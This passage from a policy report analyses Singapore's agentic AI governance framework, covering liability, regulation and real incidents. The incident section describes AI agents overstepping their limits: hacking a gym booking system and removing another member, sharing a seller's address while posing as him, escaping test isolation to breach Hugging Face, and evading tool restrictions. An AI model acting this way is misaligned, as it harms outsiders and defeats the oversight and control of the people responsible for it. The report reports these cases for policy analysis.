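For example, a junior recruiter who reads 50 applications for each of 40 vacancies a year reads 2,000 in total. If an agent forwards only the ten it ranks highest for each vacancy, the recruiter reads 400, and few of them will be the difficult cases that the agent got wrong.

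For each vacancy, the employer could have the recruiter also read five of the 40 applications that the agent rejected, chosen at random and shown without the agent's score. This would add 200 applications a year to the recruiter's reading and would also test the agent. If the agent wrongly rejected one good candidate per vacancy, or 40 a year, the recruiter would read about five of those candidates' applications over the year.

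In its advice to individuals, IMDA warns that over-reliance on AI tools can harm the development of skills such as critical thinking. Experienced recruiters who stop reading rejected applications could also lose the skill, so both they and junior staff should read the random sample.

### Whether users get responsibility without control

One objection to this dimension is that it shifts responsibility to people who control little of what an agent does. Recruiters rarely choose the model, applicants don't choose the employer's software, and Muse users can change only the settings Meta provides. Yet the November advisory tells users they remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be legally liable for them.

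Under the framework, organisations have to enable users to act responsibly. IMDA presents informing and training users as additions to the deployer's duties under the other three dimensions. It also wants users to know enough to hold the organisation accountable. On this reading, an employer can't excuse a badly designed agent by pointing to a notice telling recruiters to double-check its work.

That is a reasonable answer for employees if they have the time and authority to apply their training. A recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon can't review them properly, whatever the factsheet recommends. The employer would need to allow more time or have the agent handle fewer applications.

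The framework does less for job applicants, who may get neither information nor control. It helps users of personal agents least, because it is meant for organisations that deploy agents, and people using an agent at home often have no such organisation behind it. The November advisory tells users to restrict permissions, but they can do so only if the product allows it. IMDA acknowledges in the OpenClaw case study that limiting an agent's actions within an application depends on the controls that application offers.

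The companies that make personal agents are better placed to solve this. An agent that started with read-only access and asked before sharing a home address would protect people who never read the advisory.

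## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore built a system that drafts research and analysis sections for its internal reports. A user specifies the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, gather sources and produce a draft in seconds. IMDA uses the case to show how a company can divide responsibility among its own staff, as part of the framework's second dimension, making humans meaningfully accountable.

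### How PwC divides the work

PwC gives four groups separate duties:

- The use-case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
- The technology risk team helps to assess security and compliance risks, and advises on controls such as which data sources the agents may use.
- The developers, a unit called AI Factory, choose the model, write the prompts, build the guardrails and manage model updates.
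- The reviewers, who are users and subject specialists, check and correct each draft before anyone relies on it.

Suppose the agents' draft quotes an outdated tax rate and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer should have checked the rate. AI Factory needs to find out why the agents used an old source, and the use-case owner needs to ask whether reviewers have enough time. PwC's division of responsibilities makes it fairly clear who has to fix what, but less clear who could suspend the system if such errors kept appearing, because the risk team only advises. A company copying the scheme should specify who has that authority.

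IMDA also offers a general division of duties. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and data limits, product teams build and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and test them, and users follow the policies and report faults. PwC's use-case owner is a useful addition, because senior leaders who approve dozens of agents can't follow each one closely.

PwC built the system itself, and a person reviews every draft. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts without review and several outside companies supply its parts.

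### The companies behind a bought-in agent

IMDA divides the supply chain for AI agents into six kinds of party: model developers, platform providers, system providers (who build the agents), tool providers, deployers and end users. One organisation can have several roles, as PwC does.

Under the framework, the deployer and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does. IMDA therefore advises deployers to set out each supplier's obligations in a contract, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

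A deployer that buys an agent from a vendor may not know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the vendor stores and uses data. IMDA suggests that the deployer require the vendor to disclose these things and ask for features such as access keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of its tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the deployer should consider using another product, building its own, or giving the agent a narrower task.

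A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. The shop's only realistic option may be to give the agent a smaller job.

### One wrong payment

Suppose the online retailer from earlier sections rents an agent to pay its suppliers. A small software firm built the agent on a large company's platform, using a third company's model. The agent looks up bank details in an online supplier directory run by a fourth company.

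The retailer owes a kettle maker S$40,000. A finance clerk asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. The directory returns the account number of a different company with almost the same name, and the agent sends the S$40,000 there.

| Party | What IMDA's advice means here | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk (user) | Follow the retailer's policies and report the mistake promptly | Whether the clerk is at fault if the agent never displayed the account number |
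| Retailer (deployer) | Answer for the payment; set a checkpoint for large ones; agree terms with suppliers | How much of the loss it can pass on |
| Software firm (system provider) | Disclose what the agent can do, and provide logs, if the retailer asks | Whether it should have built in a check of new account numbers |
| Directory (tool provider) | Nothing directly; the retailer should connect only trusted tools | Whether it owes accurate data to a company that may not be its customer |
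| Platform provider | Meet any security terms in its contract | Whether it should have vetted the directory |
| Model developer | Meet any performance guarantee in its contract | Whether a model should notice that the names differ |

Most of the advice is for the retailer, because IMDA wrote the framework for deployers. The framework addresses the other companies mainly through what the retailer can get them to agree to.

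The retailer still owes the kettle maker S$40,000, since paying the wrong company doesn't normally settle a debt. It can ask the company that received the money to return it, and may be able to sue if that company refuses. If the money is gone, the retailer will seek compensation from the software firm. But if the retailer pays S$500 a month for the agent and the contract limits the firm's liability to a year's fees, it can recover at most S$6,000 and loses the other S$34,000. The retailer may have no contract with the directory, which the software firm chose.

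The retailer also has to establish what happened. The directory may have returned the wrong account, it may have returned both companies' accounts and the agent picked the wrong one, or a fraudster may have altered the entry. Each explanation suggests that a different party is responsible, and the retailer can tell them apart only with a log of the agent's exchange with the directory. The advice to ask for logs of tool calls is therefore probably the most valuable part of IMDA's guidance on vendors, at least once a dispute has started.

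A simple control would have made most of this unnecessary. If the payment software had blocked payments to any account the retailer had not already approved, a person would have had to confirm the new account number with the kettle maker before the payment went through.

### What the law already covers

When IMDA calls a deployer accountable, it means the deployer must answer for the agent and put things right. Legal liability, the duty to compensate someone, comes from outside the framework. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law and carries no penalty. Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute and continues to rely on existing laws and voluntary frameworks, according to a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026).

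Singapore's existing laws still apply when a company uses an agent. When asked in October 2025 about its plans to regulate agents, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the laws that cover many AI risks. If a retailer's refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can't avoid its data protection duties by blaming the software.

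Private claims are less straightforward. In May 2026 IMDA released a 36-page discussion paper called "Legal Responsibility for AI Agents". A working group of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry had met between March and May to discuss the subject, according to PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* (2026). The paper is limited to civil liability, as Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* notes. The consultancy Access Partnership summarises its assessment of several areas of law:

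- Product liability could help users, but Singapore's current rules focus on physical goods.
- Agency law, under which a person can be bound by what a representative does, has limited use because an AI agent is not a legal person.
- Technology-neutral statutes govern conduct that involves agents but don't settle who must compensate whom.

Much therefore depends on contract and negligence. The kettle maker has the easiest claim, because its contract with the retailer lets it demand its S$40,000 without proving anything about the agent. The retailer would find it much harder to sue the directory, because without a contract it would have to show that the directory owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss.

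According to Access Partnership, the paper concludes that existing law may deal with many situations, but that claimants will struggle to prove what went wrong, who was responsible and whether the harm was foreseeable. The paper uses a hypothetical case in which a user asks a personal assistant agent to book a class at midnight. When its usual route is blocked, the agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers. The user only wanted a class, and the companies that made the agent may never have seen it do anything similar.

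Even if everyone in the supply chain took the relevant precautions, an agent could still cause harm that nobody anticipated. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* lists factors the discussion paper considers relevant in such cases, including transparency, whether those who benefit from the agent also carry the risk, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. In the cloud case, these factors might favour the user, who could reasonably expect a booking assistant not to hack anyone, but they don't determine how the companies should share the loss.

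A claimant might still cite the agentic framework in court as evidence of what a careful deployer does, and a deployer might cite it in its own defence, but it is uncertain how much weight a judge would give it. When Cai Yinzhou, an MP, asked in August what standard of care applies to deployers of agents that act without human review, MDDI replied that deployers should have clear oversight roles and controls in proportion to the risk, but did not name a legal standard.

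### What banks will have to show

Financial institutions face firmer expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

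MAS's AI risk management guidelines are final but not yet in effect. Financial institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that MAS also plans to consult institutions in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

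MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and to make clear who is accountable for them. An institution will also be accountable for the AI in its services when another company developed, operates or provides that AI (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)). If a vendor's agent paid the wrong supplier, the bank using it could therefore not satisfy MAS by blaming the vendor, although it could still seek compensation from the vendor.

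MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not in itself an offence. But MAS supervises financial institutions and can take poor compliance into account when it assesses their risk. IMDA has no comparable power over an online retailer.

MAS is also working on how agents access financial services. In July, it published a white paper with banks and technology firms, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended action before it happens (Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026)). Companies have tested the approach in areas including payments and compliance reviews.

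In a speech on 19 November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that a bank can't tell whether an agent is acting with its customer's full authority or within its instructions. "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" he asked. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol to give banks information on who an agent represents, what it may do, and how reliable it is. Chia advised consumers not to give agents their login details until better safeguards exist.

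These checks would stop an agent that had no authority to pay S$40,000, but the retailer's agent had that authority and was following its instructions. The checks would catch the payment to the wrong kettle company only if the agent's mandate listed the accounts it could pay.

### The government's review in late 2026

Several MPs asked about agents in October, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. Teo replied in writing on 6 October that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). No Singapore agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent.

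The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, told Parliament that the risks of agents are "extensions of existing challenges" and that existing guidelines and regulations apply. Elysia Tan reports that he also urged private companies to take appropriate care when they deploy agents. He added that sectoral regulators work with operators of critical services to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not" in her paraphrase.

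Alex Yam, another MP, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. OpenAI had found the Australian breach in August but told Australia only weeks later. Tan Kiat How did not point to such a duty. He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly, but can't wait for others to report that they are hacking it (AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026)). Criminals won't report themselves, so this is a good argument for strong defences, but it is a weaker argument against requiring reports from companies such as OpenAI, which know about incidents that the victims may not have noticed.

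On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, described a less formal approach. He said Singapore had asked major technology companies for full transparency and quicker information-sharing, and that they had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, 2026).

In November Tin Pei Ling, an MP, proposed a national digital identity system for agents, with a registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but did not commit to building one. She said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether it needed a national registry (AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026)). IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether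 the internet's domain name system could identify agents. GovTech also plans a registry of government AI agents that will record the officers responsible for them.

"Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau said. If the agent had identified itself, a registry would help a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm, such as the cloud provider in IMDA's example. It would do little to help the retailer, which knows every company involved but not which was at fault.

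None of these steps makes the agentic framework binding, and the government has not said how serious a harm would have to be to change that. Its AI strategy promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and Alex Yeo, an MP, asked in July what thresholds it would use (MDDI (2026)). In a later reply, MDDI named three factors from its answer to him: how organisations use the technology, what harms may arise, and how well existing measures work. A company can't tell from these factors whether its agent is likely to face regulation.

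### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Speed is a strong argument for guidance over legislation. IMDA revised the agentic framework within four months. MAS, by contrast, opened its consultation on AI guidelines in November 2025, issued them eleven months later, and won't expect full compliance until October 2028. Agents may be very different by then, and a statute could be even harder to revise than the guidelines.

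The government has also argued that the technical basis for strict rules is incomplete. In February Cai asked how the government would audit AI models for compliance with its governance framework, and MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". A law requiring agents to pass a safety test would need a suitable test, and IMDA released its own kit for testing agents only in October.

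Guidance also leaves room to experiment. Chia expects lessons about both benefits and safeguards from a planned MAS trial in which agents will manage company funds and make payments with digital money. Financial institutions seem to like this flexibility. Benicia Tan reports that respondents to MAS's consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, though companies have an interest in avoiding detailed rules.

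MPs have raised most of the objections, usually as questions. In May, Sylvia Lim raised the lack of enforcement by asking about "enforceable standards". A retailer that saves money by dropping its check on new bank accounts may never pay for that decision if someone else bears the loss from a wrong payment.

Yam asked about incident reporting. The Personal Data Protection Act already requires organisations to report certain serious data breaches, but a payment to the wrong kettle company exposes no customer's data and would probably fall outside that duty. Without reports of mistaken payments, IMDA has no reliable way to learn how often agents pay the wrong account, and it needs that kind of information to revise its guidance well.

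In May, Cai asked whether the government was considering strict liability for cases where some risk remains despite precautions (MDDI (2026)). Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. But a small deployer could have to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect or change.

The arguments for guidance are strongest against detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date. They are less convincing against a duty to report serious incidents or a fairer way to resolve disputes, because neither depends on a settled method for testing agents. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, IMDA's discussion paper mentions simplified dispute resolution, legal or evidential presumptions, and sector-specific liability rules as possible measures, but calls for further study.

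The best way to handle the problem of proof seems to be for courts to presume that the company holding an agent's logs was at fault unless it shows otherwise. In the retailer's case, the software firm would have to produce the record of what the directory returned and what the agent did with it. Courts would also have to count missing logs against whoever should have kept them, because otherwise companies would have a reason to record less.

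## The agent incidents of 2026 compared with the framework's advice

In 2026 one AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and another gave out its user's home address. Both incidents happened in everyday use, which IMDA wrote the agentic framework for. In two other incidents, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' real systems, mainly while the companies were testing them. The framework barely covers developers' testing of their own models.

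### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne, asked an agent to get him a place in an often over-booked pilates class, according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

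Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place as a test. Bird asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had long used this kind of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

In IMDA's terms, this was an unauthorised action that also disrupted a connected system. The relevant safeguard is a software-enforced requirement for human approval before irreversible actions. Nobody approved the removal beforehand, so that safeguard was missing or ineffective. It is hard to establish what limits Bird had set, because the public accounts rest largely on his description and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode.

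A deployer could easily have underestimated this risk, because booking a gym class resembles scheduling meetings, which IMDA uses as its example of reversible work because the agent can reschedule after a mistake. Removing someone else from a full waiting list is much harder to reverse. A booking tool that could change only Bird's own reservations would have prevented the harm even if the agent had misread his question as an instruction.

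### The keyboard sale

In the keyboard sale mentioned earlier, Meta's Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's home address without his knowledge (also reported in Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026). Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him (Bot Mutiny, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address*, 2026, relaying the Guardian's reporting).

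The buyer came with his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes and left. An hour later Muse sent an apology for having "got tied up". The buyer thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, but Robb didn't message him personally until a day after the visit.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that a standing message setting let Muse reply to buyers, but the seller, Robb, expected to approve any visit separately. The one setting therefore allowed both harmless replies like "still available" and riskier ones that shared a home address.

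IMDA would class the disclosure as a data breach. By Robb's account, there was no separate approval step for disclosing the address. Nobody told the buyer that he was dealing with an agent, although IMDA advises telling people this. Muse's false claim that Robb was at home is harder to classify. It was an erroneous action, but IMDA's examples of such actions are mistakes like wrong appointment dates, not messages in which an agent poses as its user.

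Meta develops AI models, but in this incident it was also a deployer. IMDA's framework covers organisations that deploy agents to external users, so its advice on approvals and disclosure applies to a consumer product like Muse. Meta was not obliged to follow that advice, and the incident happened in Canada.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The main one was an unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

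The agents nevertheless found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

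The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face found the break-in first, through AI software that looks for unusual activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and was still checking whether the breach affected partners' or customers' data. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

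The incident involved unauthorised actions, a data breach and disruption, since the agents' activity had also caused an outage at OpenAI in early July. Three of the safeguards that IMDA recommends bear on it:

- Isolation was present but failed.
- Real-time monitoring was absent. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run that software on these tests.
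- Escalation failed. One team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That supports IMDA's advice, but the estimate may be generous because OpenAI made it in August, after studying the incident and improving its monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The monitor it had in July might have done worse.

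OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. IMDA's advice allows for halting the agent first. The difference matters when an attack moves this fast. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, which would be about 180 every half hour if the agents had spread them evenly over a weekend.

The incident also illustrates IMDA's warning about emergent behaviour in groups of agents. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent then wrote "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. Testing one agent alone would have missed that exchange, and OpenAI did not expect these agents to form a group.

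### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported four kinds of unintended action by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as "minimal" but leaves out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check that assessment for most of the cases.

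More is public about a false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The police marked the tip as spam but stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

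Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

The tip fits IMDA's category of erroneous actions better than its category of unauthorised actions, because Anthropic had asked Claude to carry out tasks on the pages it visited. The cases where Claude got around a restriction were unauthorised actions.

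A checkpoint before each form submission would have shown a person the false tip, so this safeguard was also missing or ineffective. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission, so any limit Anthropic had set there failed.

IMDA's advice could have led a developer to test on live webpages or to avoid them. IMDA recommends testing under realistic conditions, and randomly selected live webpages are about as realistic as a test can be, but it also tells testers to weigh realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early. A copy of the police site with a form that sent nothing would have tested the same behaviour without involving the police. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

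### The safeguards compared

| Incident | Setting | IMDA's category of harm | Safeguard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym booking | Personal use | Unauthorised action; disruption | Approval before irreversible actions | Absent or ineffective |
| Keyboard sale | Consumer product | Data breach | Separate approval before sharing the address | Absent, by the seller's account |
| Keyboard sale | Consumer product | Erroneous action | Telling the buyer that he was dealing with an agent | Absent |
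| Hugging Face | Developer's test | Unauthorised actions; data breach; disruption | Isolation | Present, but failed |
| Hugging Face | Developer's test | The same | Real-time monitoring | Absent from these tests |
| Hugging Face | Developer's test | The same | Escalation of early warnings | Failed |
| False police tip | Developer's test | Erroneous action | Approval before sending communications | Absent or ineffective |
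| Claude getting around restrictions | Developer's tests and internal use | Unauthorised actions | Limits on tools and access | Present, but failed |

The table can make the safeguards look better than they are, because after an incident it is easy to find a safeguard that would have prevented it. Bird would have had to think of requiring his approval for cancellations before he knew that the agent could cancel other people's places. IMDA's general rule about irreversible actions would have helped him only if his software could identify such actions.

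It can also be unclear whether an agent acted on its own. In February an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a software maintainer, apparently to pressure him into accepting its code. Willison (2026) thought an agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that its operator could just as easily have told it to. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, which would help settle the question if the operator kept such a record and was willing to share it.

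### Harm to people who never chose the agent

The main victim at the gym was another member, who had no part in Bird's decision to use OpenClaw. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to take part in Anthropic's. The keyboard sale harmed both sides, since Robb lost control of his address and the buyer's family made a wasted trip.

Users can restrict an agent's permissions or stop using it, but outsiders can do neither. The framework's fourth dimension is about informing and training users, so it does little for outsiders unless they deal with the agent directly, as the keyboard buyer did. The other dimensions protect outsiders indirectly, by limiting what the agent can do to external systems.

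Telling the people affected would help them limit the damage, but the agentic framework gives no advice on this. Hugging Face had already found its intruders, so a warning from OpenAI would have mattered most in the days before 16 July. The Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic to learn that an AI had written the tip. If officers had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead.

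### Whether a deployer's framework should cover developers

IMDA never meant the framework to govern OpenAI's or Anthropic's laboratories, so judging it by the Hugging Face breach would be like judging a guide for airlines by a crash during a manufacturer's test flight.

There is also some evidence that these tests exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic concluded in September that the misbehaviour in its own earlier hacking incidents during cybersecurity exercises was unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

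But deployers don't always use the developer's own software. Bird ran Claude through OpenClaw, which lacks some of the protections in the developer's products. The 100-fold reduction may therefore be weak evidence about an agent that a company builds from a purchased model and open-source parts.

Developers are sometimes deployers too. A company whose staff use an agent for their own work is a deployer in IMDA's sense, as GovTech is with its coding assistants. Anthropic's report covers internal use as well as evaluations, and the framework's advice on permissions, approvals and monitoring applies directly to the internal use.

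Isolation and monitoring would be as useful to a laboratory running the tests as to a bank, and OpenAI has since strengthened both. Deployers can't fix some of the causes, however. OpenAI found that training had reinforced its model's tendency to cheat. A retailer can tell its refund agent to stop when it gets stuck, but it can't retrain the model. OpenAI is now changing that training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

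The closest fit among Singapore's other measures is the 2024 framework for generative AI, which addresses model developers and covers testing, security and incident reporting, but it is also voluntary. The October starter kit helps organisations test agents but places no duty on foreign developers. The government has not pointed to any duty for AI developers to report incidents, though it is reviewing its safeguards. Existing laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act may apply to particular harms, but no Singapore measure described so far sets binding rules for how a developer isolates or monitors the models it tests.

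This leaves deployers exposed to incidents they can't prevent. A Singaporean company could follow all of IMDA's advice and still be hacked by another company's test agents, as Hugging Face was. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether following the framework reduces incidents

No one has measured whether organisations that follow the framework have fewer incidents. The four cases can't be used to test this, because they became public for reasons unrelated to the framework. Nothing in the accounts indicates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Bird was trying to follow it. The accounts also omit the many tasks that agents completed without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

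A proper comparison would need many companies. Suppose 200 companies follow the framework and 200 similar ones don't, and over a year the first group has five serious incidents and the second has ten. The halved rate could be due to chance, because even if the framework made no difference, 15 incidents would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

Companies that adopt voluntary guidance are probably more careful to begin with, which would make the framework look more effective than it is. But companies that follow IMDA's advice on logging would notice more of their agents' mistakes, so they could report more incidents than companies that keep no logs.

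## How the framework was received and what other governments have done

Much of the early praise for the agentic framework came from organisations that had helped IMDA write it. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* quotes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and the AI testing firm Resaro, and reports that IMDA had consulted large technology companies and testing firms. All three companies are listed as contributors to Version 1.5.

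Their remarks were closely related to their own businesses. Elsie Tan of AWS, which rents out computing infrastructure, said that agents need safeguards built into infrastructure, along with human judgement. Serene Sia of Google Cloud mentioned two protocols that Google had created for agents. April Chin, Resaro's co-chief executive, said the framework laid foundations for "AI agent assurance", which is what her firm sells. They may well be right, but none of them is quoted mentioning a weakness in the framework.

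### Contributors and outsiders

In Version 1.5, IMDA thanks 62 organisations under the heading "Industry" and eight Singaporean government bodies. The industry list ranges from Tencent and Mastercard to small start-ups, but includes no trade union or consumers' association. This may help explain why the framework does so little for job applicants and others who never chose to deal with an agent.

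IMDA's list of contributors is incomplete. The law firm Rajah & Tann says it supplied some of the additions in Version 1.5 but is not on the list. The list includes the Gradient Institute, which published the report by Reid and colleagues that IMDA cites on multi-agent risks.

Outsiders were also mostly favourable. The consultancy Code Partners calls the framework "better than most" in *When AI Starts Acting*, because it deals with how to control agents in practice while other regions are stuck in high-level ethical debates. The day after Version 1.5 came out, an Australian blog on digital government urged Australian public agencies to study it (eGovAU's *Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026)).

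Most law firms summarised the framework's advice for clients with little criticism. They have a mild incentive to treat it as important, since companies that take it seriously may pay for help following it.

### The main criticisms

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the most far-reaching objection. It argues that Singapore's framework, the EU AI Act and two others all assume good design can make humans meaningfully accountable. It disputes that assumption with what it calls an impossibility theorem, a mathematical argument about the limits of any system for assigning accountability.

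How much this damages the framework depends on what accountability means. Suppose agents from four companies together send the online retailer's S$40,000 to the wrong account, and nobody could have foreseen it. It may be impossible to find anyone at fault, but the retailer still owes its supplier the money, and IMDA can still hold the retailer accountable as the deployer.

The objection is stronger against approval checkpoints. An employee who approves one agent's request can't foresee what three other agents will do with the result, so the approval may not give meaningful control. IMDA partly concedes this, acknowledging that agents' actions can emerge from their interactions and that involving many parties can diffuse accountability.

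Rajah & Tann notes in its guide to AI law that the framework addresses accountability but leaves open how to divide legal liability and how far an agent can bind the company it acts for. If a retailer's purchasing agent orders 105,000 kettles instead of 10,500, the retailer needs to know whether it has to pay for them all. IMDA discussed liability in its May discussion paper but did not settle the question.

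An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch calls for registries of agents and compares an unregistered agent to "an unvetted contractor with building access and no sign-in sheet". Version 1.5 of the framework already advises each organisation to issue and track its agents' identities centrally, so a registry would add little for a company's own agents unless it were compulsory.

The main reservation in the press was also that the framework has no legal force. In *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks*, Siew (2026) pointed out that the framework imposes no requirements and contrasted it with the EU's tougher rules. As described earlier, the government's answer is that existing laws apply and guidance can change quickly.

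IMDA responded to its critics most fully in Version 1.5, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies. It lists what IMDA changed, but not which suggestions IMDA rejected or why, so a critic whose point is missing can't tell whether IMDA considered it.

### Whether it was the first of its kind

At launch, MDDI called the framework the "first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises" on deploying agents responsibly. Many repetitions of this claim are broader than the original. For example, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first framework to address the governance of agents at all.

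Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) and the academic assessment *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describe the framework as the first designed specifically for agents. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) more cautiously calls it "one of the first comprehensive policy responses worldwide".

The framework was not the first publication on governing AI agents. In 2025 the World Economic Forum published *AI Agents in Action*, a report on evaluating and governing agents. IMDA cites it for the distinction between action-space and autonomy, which is central to the framework. Teo later launched the framework at the Forum's annual meeting. Industry groups had also written about parts of the subject. OpenID, which develops login standards, published a paper on agent identity in 2025.

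Two other Singaporean agencies published on AI agents before IMDA did. CSA released its draft addendum on securing agents in October 2025, three months before Version 1.0 of IMDA's framework, and GovTech had released its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework.

MDDI's claim holds despite these examples because it includes the words "comprehensive" and "enterprises". The Forum is not a government. CSA's addendum was a draft and covered security, whereas IMDA's framework also covers who is responsible inside a company, when a person must approve an action, and what users should know. GovTech's document is the strongest counterexample, but it is more technical.

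The claim therefore holds if it means the first general guide from a government for companies that deploy agents. Even then, it is hard to rule out an earlier, similar guide from another government in another language, so Withers' wording is the safest.

Being first is also weak evidence of quality. Companies that designed agents around Version 1.0 went four months without the advice to prefer structural controls over written instructions, which is probably the most useful advice in Version 1.5.

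### What other governments have done

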